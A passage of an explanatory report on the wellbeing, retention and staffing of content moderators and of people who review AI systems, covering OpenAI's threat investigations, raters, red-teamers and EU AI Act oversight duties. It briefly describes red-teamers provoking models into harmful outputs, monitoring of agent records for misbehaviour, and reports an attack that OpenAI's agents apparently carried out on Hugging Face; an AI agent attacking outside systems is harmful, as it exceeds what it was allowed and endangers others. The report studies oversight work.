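Secondary traumatic stress hardly changed among the 131 moderators. Their average score went from 20.2 in the first three months to 21.2 at the end, a difference that was not statistically significant. The scale runs from 10 to 50, and scores up to 22 are low. Burnout rose from 16.9 to 18.0, and satisfaction from helping people fell from 45.2 to 43.6. Both changes were statistically significant but small. The paper concludes that moderators in the programme were not at significant risk of increased distress during the study.

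Without a control group, the study cannot show how much of this was due to the programme. Moderators might have stayed just as well without it, as they got used to the work. TaskUs also screens applicants with a psychological test and tells them what the job involves, so it may have started with unusually resilient people. Savio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw firm causal conclusions, but elsewhere they overstate the result by describing it as evidence of the programme's protective effect.

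Savio and colleagues argue that it would have been unethical to deny some moderators support. That worry is reasonable, but TaskUs could still run a comparison in which every team eventually gets the programme. For example, it could introduce the next version to half of its teams in January and the other half in July, and compare the two groups in June. Savio and colleagues also suggest comparing different programmes, or different amounts of the same one.

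Another problem is that 180 people did not complete a third survey. They may have left the company, joined too late or chosen not to respond, and the researchers don't know how many did each. Readers can use the published averages to work out how the two groups compared while both were still answering.

| Average score | Third survey available (131) | No third survey (180) |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress, 0–3 months | 20.2 | 21.8 |
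| Secondary traumatic stress, 5–10 months | 20.4 | 22.3 |
| Burnout, 0–3 months | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| Burnout, 5–10 months | 17.7 | 19.4 |

The people who dropped out of the data were somewhat worse off on both measures, as one would expect if moderators under more strain were more likely to leave, but the differences were small. The study also excluded anyone who did not complete a second survey, including those who resigned in their first few months, so it provides the least evidence about the people a retention programme most needs to help.

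All six authors work in TaskUs's wellness research division. They did not run the programme or manage the participants, and they published some unwelcome results, such as the rise in burnout. Still, the company has an interest in showing clients that its moderators are safe. It also has records of which moderators resigned. Matching those records to the survey answers, with the participants' consent, would have revealed much more about retention than another questionnaire. Savio and colleagues recommend that future studies track attrition and absence.

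### Pay, contracts and sick leave

Studies have linked better terms of employment to fewer departures, though mostly in other occupations. North Carolina paid an extra $1,800 a year to certain teachers of mathematics, science or special education in poor or low-performing schools. Charles Clotfelter and colleagues (2008) compared them with teachers who did not qualify and estimated that the bonus cut turnover by about 17%. If 30 in 100 teachers would have left in a year without the bonus, about 25 would have left with it. The effect of the allowance for British asylum caseworkers is less clear, because changes in hiring could explain much of the fall in attrition.

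A bonus could also persuade a moderator to stay when she ought to leave for her health. An employer can reduce this risk by paying the bonus in small, frequent instalments, and by letting her keep her share if she leaves or changes jobs on medical advice.

Direct employment would address another kind of insecurity. Most moderators work for contractors and can lose their jobs when the platform drops the contractor. Oman Observer reports that 2,000 workers in Barcelona were sent home in April 2025 after Meta ended a contract with Telus. Moderators employed by the platform could more easily move to another team, and they might earn more. Arindrajit Dube and Ethan Kaplan estimated in 2010 that outsourcing lowered the wages of US cleaners by 4–7% and of security guards by 8–24%. Higher pay and more security would probably reduce departures, but these wage estimates do not test that.

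A career path lets moderators leave the review queue without leaving the company. A moderator could go on to train recruits, check decisions or help write the rules, and the employer would keep what she knows. Vermont's managers credited a career ladder, along with higher salaries, with keeping their disability examiners. But there are far fewer senior posts than moderators. In a team of 100 with four promotions a year, most people will leave before their turn comes, so promotion cannot be the only relief from distressing material.

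Paid sick leave lets someone recover from a bad week without resigning. Heather Hill (2013) found that US workers with paid sick leave were about 25% less likely to leave their jobs than similar workers without it. Jobs with sick pay tend to be better in other ways, and she could not adjust for all of them. For a moderator, the leave would have to cover mental illness on the same terms as physical illness and start on the first day of absence, since an absence after a distressing image may last only two or three days.

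Benefits can also keep people in jobs they want to leave. Brigitte Madrian estimated in 1994 that US workers with health insurance from their employer were about 25% less likely to leave voluntarily, because they would lose their cover. Counselling that stops on a moderator's last day could have the same effect. An employer that continued it for a year or two afterwards might lose a few more staff, but the others would stay because they could do the work.

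### Union demands and the Facebook settlement

Moderators have asked for many of these measures themselves. The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, launched in Nairobi in April 2025, wants technology companies to apply eight protocols throughout their supply chains. According to Oman Observer, these include limits on exposure time, realistic quotas, round-the-clock counselling, mental health training, living wages and the right to join a union. In earlier open letters described by Steiger and colleagues, Facebook moderators also demanded hazard pay and an end to outsourcing.

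Telus said it already complied with the alliance's demands, and Meta said it audited its contractors to check that they provided the required support on site. Telus also estimated that less than 5% of the content its moderators reviewed was distressing. Even if that is right, a moderator who reviews 900 videos a day could still see up to 45 distressing ones daily.

The right to organise may matter more than its place on the list suggests, because moderators could use it to check whether the other promises are kept. It is also the most disputed of the promises. Fifteen workers in Türkiye are suing Telus over dismissals that they say followed their union activity. Telus says it respects the right to organise, and that a Labour Ministry report found the dismissals were based on performance.

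In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators. The settlement covered more than 10,000 people who had worked for its contractors in four states. Each was to receive at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis such as PTSD. The average was less than $5,200 per person before lawyers' fees.

The settlement also required changes at the contractors. Moderators who viewed disturbing material were to have weekly individual sessions with a licensed counsellor and monthly group sessions, and those in crisis were to get an appointment within a day. Facebook had to provide tools that muted videos by default and showed them in black and white. Contractors had to screen applicants for emotional resilience, display information about psychological support and tell moderators how to report violations to Facebook.

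Much evidence supports only some of these requirements. Greyscale had improved the mood of Google's reviewers, and counselling has helped employees elsewhere, but screening for resilience does not predict well who will become ill. The main measures also did not change quotas or wages, which the union alliance now wants to change. The settlement applied only to the United States, so it gave no rights to the moderators in Nairobi who were reviewing similar material for the same company.

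### The evidence for each measure

None of the measures below has the support of a randomised trial that counted departures among reviewers.

| Measure | Outcome measured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Distress | Moderate for short-term mood in images (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan); no clear benefit in video (Lee and colleagues) |
| Blurring that the reviewer controls | Distress, as crowd workers imagined it | Weak (Das and colleagues); a removable blur irritated Google's reviewers |
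| Cartoon filter or pleasant videos | Distress | Weak and mixed |
| Softened text | Distress | One small trial with no measured benefit (Park and colleagues) |
| Muted sound | Distress | Weak; moderators' own accounts |
| Exposure limits | Distress | Weak; inferred from surveys taken at one time |
| Rotation | Distress | Very weak; inferred from the same surveys |
| Skipping or handing over a case | None of the three directly | Theory and testimony |
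| Counselling | Distress | Moderate in other workplaces; unclear for moderators |
| Resilience training | Distress | Weak; no control group and many missing answers (Savio and colleagues) |
| Peer support | Distress | One naval trial with no significant benefit |
| Clinical supervision | Distress and job attitudes | Moderate association in social care; cause uncertain |
| Retention bonuses | Departures | Moderate for teachers; unclear for asylum caseworkers |
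| Direct employment | None of the three directly | Indirect; higher wages in other jobs |
| Career paths | Departures | Weak; managers' accounts, with pay rising at the same time |
| Paid sick leave | Departures | Moderate association among US workers; cause uncertain |

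## People who review AI conversations and outputs

Researchers know much less about people who review AI systems than about content moderators, although some of the work is similar. Investigators at AI companies read the conversations of users who may be dangerous. Raters score a chatbot's answers so that its developer can improve them. Red-teamers provoke a system into producing harmful outputs so that the developer can fix the faults before someone exploits them. Many office workers who don't think of themselves as reviewers also spend part of the day checking what AI tools have written or done.

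| Work | What the person reads | What the person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating users | Threats, violent fantasies, plans for suicide | Whether to dismiss a case, ban the user or recommend telling the police |
| Rating conversations | Mostly everyday chats, some of them very private | A score that may affect future answers, but not what happens to the user |
| Red-teaming | Harmful outputs that the red-teamer has provoked | What to ask, and how serious the result is |
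| Supervising AI tools | Whatever the job involves | Whether to accept, correct or reject the output |

An investigator's responsibility is similar to an asylum officer's, because somebody may get hurt if she is wrong. A rater may read equally painful conversations, but it isn't her job to help the people who wrote them.

### How OpenAI investigates users

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Software scans users' messages and behaviour for signs of danger. When it flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it and the surrounding messages and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer needs this context because a message about killing a teacher may come from a novelist, a frightened pupil or someone planning to do it.

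The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a rule violation that can lead to a ban, or escalate the case for a deeper investigation. Staff then rate the overall risk against set criteria, and mental health specialists help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Some reviews have to be quick. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that full-time employees check all flagged content from teenagers before the company alerts a parent, and that it aims to send the alert within an hour of the message. Teenagers in distress often write late at night, so some reviewers have to be on duty then.

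The campaign group Common Sense Media tested these alerts by linking a dozen teen accounts to parents' accounts. Its testers wrote to ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that a technical fault may have added to the delay. The test does not show whether the software missed the messages or the reviewers didn't reach them in time.

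### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees discussed them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Some employees saw signs of real violence to come and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. Others doubted the case met the standard for a referral, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*.

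Management decided against a referral, and OpenAI banned the account. A spokeswoman later said a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

Staff from several departments met that summer to decide which users OpenAI should report to the authorities. Mint, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that they reviewed about ten cases. The investigations team wanted to report users far more often than the 15 to 30times a year then typical. The legal team argued for more privacy, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly done the same.

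Two cases show how hard it was to decide which users to report. OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing the murder of his teachers and classmates, and who uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. The company's leaders apparently judged that the first student was planning an attack and the second was fantasizing. As far as the employees knew, the Texan had not hurt anyone afterward, but that doesn't prove the leaders were right, since a real danger may pass for other reasons.

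On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people and wounded at least 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police found Van Rootselaar, 18, dead at the scene and named her as the suspect. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack. Altman later apologised to the town in a letter, and victims' families filed seven lawsuits accusing the company of wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting.

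Accounts differ on who had overruled the staff. Plaintiffs in lawsuits that followed in September claimed it was the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that experts in the legal team make these judgements (HeadTopics, *Southport Inquiry*).

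The answer matters to the staff as well as the courts. An investigator who loses an argument to a lawyer about the meaning of "imminent" may still think the process was fair, but if she believes her managers were protecting the company's image, her experience is much closer to what Jonathan Shay calls moral injury, a betrayal by someone in authority.

### The arguments over calling the police

Supporters of more referrals to the police argue that missing a real threat is worse than reporting a false one, because an unnecessary police visit can be upsetting but a shooting can't be undone. They also argue that banning a dangerous user does little to make that person less dangerous and may leave the company unable to see what they do next.

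The police may also have information that reviewers lack. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had once temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know this, and the police didn't know about the chats. Someone who knew about both might well have been more worried. But because the police already knew that she was troubled and had access to guns, we can't be confident that a referral would have prevented the attack.

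The privacy argument is that people tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise tell a therapist or nobody. If users expect a police visit for sharing a violent thought, some of the most troubled may stop asking for help or switch to an unmonitored system. OpenAI also pointed out that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

Therapists' confidentiality has limits too. In many US states, a therapist must act to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions before deciding, while an OpenAI reviewer has to judge from the text.

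Much of the disagreement is about how many false alarms to accept for each attack that a referral might stop. Suppose investigators examine 2,000 users in depth, and 4 of them will later attack someone. A strict rule picks out 1 of the 4 and 0.5% of the harmless users, while a broad rule picks out 3 of the 4 and 5% of the harmless users.

| | Future attackers referred | Harmless users referred | Future attackers missed |
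|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Broad rule | 3 | 100 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but real attackers are so rare that almost any broad rule would mostly flag people who were never going to attack anyone. Here the broad rule adds two correct referrals and 90 mistaken ones. If the police stop half of the attackers referred to them, the broad rule prevents one more attack for every 90 extra mistakes.

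Many people would accept that trade-off if the police response were a calm conversation, which might even benefit "harmless" users who needed help. It looks worse if armed officers raid a teenager's bedroom. The right threshold for OpenAI therefore depends partly on how the local police behave, which its reviewers can't control and may know little about.

### New rules and many more referrals

In its April 2026 post, OpenAI still described the test as an "imminent and credible" risk, almost the same words it had used to explain its decision on Van Rootselaar, but staff now apply the test differently. OpenAI now calls its criteria flexible, because a user may be about to attack someone without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing. It has said it would refer Van Rootselaar's account today.

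OpenAI then announced that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier figure of 15 to 30. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no way to check the number. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) also notes the lack of a baseline. The earlier figure came from people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, so the two counts may not cover the same things.

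A change in counting is unlikely to explain such a large increase, and ChatGPT's audience has grown by nowhere near 27-fold. OpenAI has probably become much more willing to call the police, though better detection may have contributed. We still don't know how many of the 200 people were dangerous. OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference. These are encouraging, but we can learn little from them about the other referrals. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data on the second half of 2026.

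The new approach probably changes the strain on investigators as well as their workload. Those who wanted more referrals should be overruled less often, which ought to reduce their moral distress. But a flexible rule gives investigators less protection from blame. Under a strict threshold, an investigator who did not recommend a referral could explain that the rule did not allow it. When she can weigh everything, a missed attack or a police visit that goes badly looks more like her own mistake.

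No published study appears to have measured how the Tumbler Ridge case affected the people who had read the chats. Mint reports that the chats made employees uncomfortable at the time, and that some were frustrated at the company's reluctance to report users. Some of those who had argued for a referral probably felt guilt or anger after the shooting, and those who had argued against it may well feel worse. Such feelings might lead someone to resign, or make them determined to stay and do the job better.

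Better software may not make the job easier to bear. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a program, called a classifier, to detect images of child sexual abuse. In early tests with partner organisations, it flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Reviewers therefore have fewer harmless images to check but still see as many abusive ones.

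The effect on each reviewer depends on her quota. If an old system flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, a reviewer who checked 200 a day would see about 20 abusive images a day. If the new classifier flagged 520, including the same 100, and her quota stayed at 200, she would see about 38. The team would finish sooner and the employer might cut staff, leaving fewer people to view the same number of abusive images. An employer that wants the reviewers to benefit should cap the number of abusive images each person sees, as well as the total number of images she checks.

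### Rating conversations on Project Lily

Hundreds of contractors read ordinary ChatGPT conversations for a programme that OpenAI calls Project Lily. Cox (2026) described the programme in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, using leaked documents and real prompts. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies so that it flatters users less and stops presenting itself as a person. For example, it shouldn't claim to know how a user feels or talk about its experience as a chef.

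For each conversation, raters summarize what the user wanted and score several possible replies from one to seven (International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*). They also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user from earlier chats, which can include the user's location. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that raters flag only obvious factual errors and other staff do safety checks.

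The raters don't see usernames, and a filter removes details such as names and phone numbers before they read the chats. OpenAI admits that the filter misses some things, especially in short conversations. In several chats, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said secret. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users imagined "some contractor somewhere" was analysing them. OpenAI says on one of its pages that people may review content to improve its models. Consumers can switch the setting off, but it is on by default.

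Anthropic told Cox that people review conversations with its chatbot, Claude, but only if the user has opted in. Google also uses human review. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, although some projects to personalise its AI do give them access to it.

Project Lily raters seem to have a much better deal than most content moderators. One contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour, or about $100,000 a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, though contract work may not offer such steady hours. The contractor found some prompts amusing but the work very repetitive, and complained that the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other.

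Those complaints suggest boredom and burnout rather than trauma. Contradictory guidelines can wear people down because a careful rater may follow one instruction exactly and lose marks under another. But this is one person's account of a workforce of hundreds. The queue also includes conversations from people who use ChatGPT as a therapist, and a rater who reads about a stranger's abuse may find the job harder than one who mostly gets recipes.

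Some raters may also think it is wrong to read these conversations, for example because users haven't properly agreed to it. Such a rater would be in a similar position to a disability examiner who thinks a rule is unjust, except that she can leave more easily if she has other clients. The high pay could still keep her there. None of the reports on Project Lily gives figures for how many contractors have left or how many turned the job down after learning what it was.

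### Red-teamers

Red-teamers help create the disturbing material they read. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a red-teamer may have to think and write like a white supremacist until it does. She then records the result, judges how harmful it could be and starts again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* calls this "interactional labor" and argues that it carries risks beyond those of content moderation because taking part in something harmful can be worse than watching it.

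The paper describes harms including moral injury, persistent guilt, poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. It combines red-teamers' own accounts with studies of other people, and contains no new measurements of red-teamers.

| Evidence cited | People involved | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews by Zhang and colleagues | Red-teamers | Accounts of guilt, moral injury, lost sleep and intrusive thoughts |
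| A newspaper essay by Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong | Two red-teamers | Their own description of a deep emotional toll |
| Anthropic's wellbeing questionnaires | Red-teamers | Measured feelings about the task, which were positive |
| A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment | Volunteers | Measured stress while giving shocks to a character they knew was not real |
| Studies of killing | US veterans and slaughterhouse workers | Higher rates of PTSD symptoms in both, and of depression and anxiety in slaughterhouse workers |

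The harms on the paper's list come from red-teamers' descriptions, while the only cited measurements of red-teamers' wellbeing were reassuring. Neither can show how common the harms are, because distressed red-teamers may be more likely to give interviews and contented ones more likely to fill in questionnaires.

Volunteers in the virtual-reality experiment became anxious even though they knew the character they were hurting was artificial, which addresses the objection that people can't feel guilty in such cases. Even those who communicated with the character only by text showed some physical signs of stress, though weaker. But feeling tense during an experiment is very different from having nightmares months later. Veterans are also a poor comparison, because the people they killed were real. A red-teamer knows that nobody gets hurt when a model writes something vile, and that finding the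 fault may protect someone.

A red-teamer also has more control than most moderators, because she chooses what to ask, knows roughly what is coming and can often stop. According to the demand-control model, this should make the work less stressful. But red-teaming depends partly on testers' own experience and identity. A tester may know how to provoke abuse of her ethnic group because she has received such abuse herself, so her most useful prompts may also be the most painful to write.

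An experiment could separate the effect of red-teaming from the effect of seeing the material. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to red-team a model and have each of the others read one red-teamer's transcripts, so that both groups saw the same material. If the red-teamers had more intrusive thoughts and worse sleep over the following weeks, that would support the claim about interactional labour. If both groups were equally affected, developers could probably use the same protections for red-teamers as for moderators.

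For now, the paper borrows ideas from occupations that share part of the work. Actors play people they despise, therapists have to come to terms with their part in a bad outcome, and conflict photographers document suffering. OpenAI's documentation on external red-teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

Many red-teamers work on short projects or look for faults for a reward, so they may have no employer to provide counselling if the work gives them nightmares. Companies may also ask them to keep the faults they find secret for security reasons, which can isolate them as non-disclosure agreements isolate moderators. Retention is also hard to define for red-teamers. If an outside expert takes part in one project and never accepts another, the developer loses her experience even though she hasn't resigned.

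### Supervising AI tools at work

Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about using AI. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI tools too much. Some respondents described a "fog" or "buzzing" that forced them to leave their computers, and some said they made more small mistakes.

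Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that oversight was associated with more strain. People whose AI work needed close checking, such as reading and interpreting text from a language model, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These figures compare how people rated themselves, not how many errors they made or how long they took.

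Among workers who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of workers who didn't report it. These figures don't compare workers by how much oversight they did. The survey links oversight to fatigue, and brain fry to plans to leave, but these links don't establish that oversight leads people to quit.

Everything in the survey was self-reported. Workers who already hate their jobs may be more likely to report both brain fry and a desire to leave. A heavy workload could also cause both. The 9-point difference is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way if 200 of the 1,488 workers had brain fry.

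Even if brain fry caused the whole difference, the effect on a team would be modest. If the share of a 100-person team with brain fry rose from 10% to 50%, the number who intend to leave would rise from about 26 to about 30, and some of those people would stay anyway. The bigger danger for an employer may be that tired supervisors stay and approve an AI agent's work without reading it properly.

An eight-month study of a 200-person US technology firm, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found evidence that AI tools can add to workloads. Rogelberg reports that employees took in more information, had less separation between work and the rest of their lives, and became more burned out. The Berkeley researchers suggest limiting AI tasks to set parts of the day and taking a break before a difficult decision.

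BCG's respondents had less brain fry when their managers provided training and support. This is plausible, though well-managed workers may be less exhausted for many reasons. BCG also advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in finding that better management helps. Bedard recommends redesigning jobs around AI instead of adding AI supervision to employees' existing work.

These were ordinary office workers, and full-time AI reviewers could do better or worse. An employer can plan a reviewer's whole day around checking, with sensible quotas and breaks, whereas an accountant with a new AI tool may have to fit the checking around her usual work. But the accountant can switch to another task when she gets tired.

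Watching AI agents can also involve more material than people could read. In autumn 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for signs that its agents had misbehaved, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Software must do most of the reading. A person who checks what the software picks out knows little about what it missed but may still have to answer for the result, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone.

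### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's main product launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He called the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny, relaying TechCrunch, reports that his main objection was to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which become more serious as systems become more capable. One of his examples was the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face.

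Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is improving its security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators.

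Robinson left because of both moral disagreement and workload. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for changes to staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes, let alone make them. In Hirschman's terms, overwork had made voice less useful and exit more attractive. He then used his departure to draw more attention to his views, with the help of a PR firm, and called for stronger incentives from outside the company.

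One resignation can't show how many of Robinson's colleagues agreed with him or wanted to leave. CBS News reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at about the same time, but no connection to his resignation has been reported. Robinson wrote reports on whole systems, so his reasons for leaving may be quite different from those of an investigator who reads violent chats all day.

Robinson also described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. This could reflect high attrition or rapid growth, which had the same effect among British asylum caseworkers.

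### What developers publish about staffing

No major AI developer appears to publish an attrition rate for its investigators, raters or red-teamers. The closest figure is a former employee's estimate for a different kind of team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen that year from about 30 to about 16. He thought people were giving up individually as the company concentrated on products.

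If nobody joined, about 14 people left in less than a year, which is 61% of the group's average size of 23. If anyone joined, more left. But the figure is an estimate from someone who was an outsider by the time he gave it, and it may count people who moved to other work inside OpenAI. The people in the group were also researchers, who could probably find another job much more easily than a moderator in Nairobi.

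OpenAI publishes other figures about its safety work. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. It also counts government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests. Without the number of reviewers, outsiders can't tell whether 700 reports a day is a manageable workload.

Staffing figures would fit naturally in the Community Safety Report. They would be useful only if they counted contractors, who don't appear in a developer's own employee turnover, and distinguished raters who resigned from those whose project ended.

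## Staffing a human review team for an AI system

AI developers publish little about their reviewers, so anyone planning a review team has to use figures from other jobs, such as content moderation and adjudication. The value of those figures depends on how similar the jobs are to reviewing AI systems, and no published study appears to have compared the three directly.

### How far the evidence carries over

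| | Content moderators | Adjudicators | Reviewers of an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Images, videos and posts | Records, and sometimes an interview with the applicant | Mostly text, such as chats and records of what an AI agent did |
| Volume | Up to 900 videos a day | About one disability decision per working day | Varies widely |
| Authority | Remove, restrict or escalate | Grant or refuse a claim, subject to appeal | Anything from scoring an answer to stopping the system |
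| Employer | Usually a contractor | The state | A developer, a contractor or a company that uses the system |
| Blame | Falls mostly on the platform | Falls on the agency, and sometimes on a named official | Unsettled |

The evidence on distressing material applies best to reviewers who check flagged images, because the child abuse pictures uploaded to a chatbot are much the same as those a moderator sees. It applies less well to reviewers who read chats. Text is less vivid than video, but a reviewer who spends six minutes reading a suicidal teenager's messages learns far more about him than a moderator learns about a boy in a 15-second clip, and in that respect the reviewer's work is closer to an asylum officer's.

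Reviewers' authority could matter just as much. A reviewer who can stop a dangerous system has more control than most moderators, which should make the job easier to bear. A reviewer who can only recommend stopping it may end up in the same position as the OpenAI staff who wanted to call the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar.

Attrition rates are the riskiest figures to borrow from other jobs. Some African moderators stayed in jobs they hated because they could not afford to move again, while a safety specialist in San Francisco may have another offer within weeks, so two teams reading identical chats could lose staff at very different rates. An employer can use the rates for disability examiners and asylum caseworkers to test a plan, but shouldn't treat them as forecasts.

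The cost of training is easier to carry over, because recruits take up experienced colleagues' time whatever the material is.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or basic rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

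The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, along with many tools that help officials decide claims for benefits or asylum. It doesn't include content moderation or ordinary chatbots. Article 26 would therefore cover an official who checks an AI tool's advice on asylum claims, but generally not the people who investigate ChatGPT users.

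Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, avoid trusting them too readily, disregard or override their decisions, and stop them. Agent Liability EU argues in a commentary that a stop procedure is not effective if three levels of management have to approve it. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Bluenote Logic's *Deployers's obligations* also lists this duty.

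The EU has postponed these duties. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Omnibus did not delay the whole Act. The wording on competence, training, authority and support is unchanged in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

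Article 26 sets no minimum number of reviewers, maximum caseload or exposure limit, and leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. "Support" could reasonably include counselling for someone who reads accounts of torture all day, but the article does not mention it. Even a well-trained reviewer with formal authority to override the system can't use it properly if she has 20 seconds per case. An organisation that wants to comply in practice therefore has to work out how many reviewers it needs.

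### From cases to headcount

Suppose an AI system produces 2,000 cases a day that need a human decision. Each case takes six minutes to read, and a second reviewer independently reads 20% of them. Reviewers spend at most four hours a day on cases. Leave, illness and training take up 20% of their working days.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 2,000 × 6 minutes | 200 hours a day |
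| Second readings | 20% of 200 hours | 40 hours a day |
| Reviewers on duty | 240 hours ÷ 4 hours | 60 |
| Trained reviewers, five-day cover | 60 ÷ 0.8 | 75 |
| Trained reviewers, seven-day cover | 60 × 7 ÷ (5 × 0.8) | 105 |

The last step divides the 420 shifts in a seven-day week by the four shifts that each person works on average. In general, the number of trained reviewers is

*N* = *V* × *t* × (1 + *s*) ÷ (*L* × *a*) × *d*/5,

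where *V* is the number of cases a day, *t* the hours per reading, *s* the share of cases read twice, *L* the daily limit in hours, *a* the share of working days on which a reviewer is available, and *d* the number of days a week the team operates.

A team of 75 is enough only if the system produces cases on five days a week. If cases also arrive at weekends, a team that closes on those days still needs 105 people, because it has to read 14,000 cases in five days instead of 10,000. A threat that a user typed on Friday night would also wait until Monday.

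All the inputs are invented, and changing just one can alter the answer considerably.

| Change | Five-day cover | Seven-day cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 105 |
| Eight minutes per reading | 100 | 140 |
| Two people read every case | 125 | 175 |
| Two-hour limit | 150 | 210 |
| Six-hour limit | 50 | 70 |
| 70% availability | 86 | 120 |

The daily limit on distressing material affects team size most, although the evidence for any particular number of hours is weak. The calculation treats every case as distressing. If only half of the reading time involved distressing material, each reviewer could read for six hours a day within the three-hour limit, and a team of 50 would be enough. An employer should therefore find out how much of the queue is distressing before hiring.

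A team of 75 has exactly enough time for an average day's work, so it cannot catch up after a busy day. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of work that people share with AI, shows that a queue is stable only if the arriving work takes less human time than the staff have. Waits also lengthen when some cases take much longer than others. If the employer plans for reviewers to use 90% of their reading time on an average day, it needs 83 people for five-day cover.

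Even small teams need enough people to cover every shift. Keeping two reviewers on duty at all hours, in eight-hour shifts, requires a team of at least 11, even if only a few cases arrive each night.

### Replacing the people who leave

A team of 75 would lose about 14 people a year at the disability examiners' average attrition rate of 19%, and about 35 at the 46% recorded among British asylum caseworkers. If training takes six months, half of a year's recruits are in training at any time. The table again uses an assumed ratio of one experienced teacher to three trainees.

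| | 19% attrition | 46% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements needed each year | 14 | 35 |
| Trainees in post at any time | 7 | 17 |
| Experienced reviewers needed to teach them | 2 | 6 |
| Total staff needed to keep 75 people reading cases | 85 | 100 |

The last row includes extra reviewers to cover for the teachers, and allows for turnover among those extra reviewers. The employer with higher attrition pays about 15 more salaries to review the same number of cases. That money could instead fund better pay or a lower caseload, if either would reduce attrition.

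These figures also hold only if every recruit finishes training. If a quarter drop out, the employer has to hire about 19 people a year at the lower rate and 46 at the higher one.

### What happens when posts stay empty

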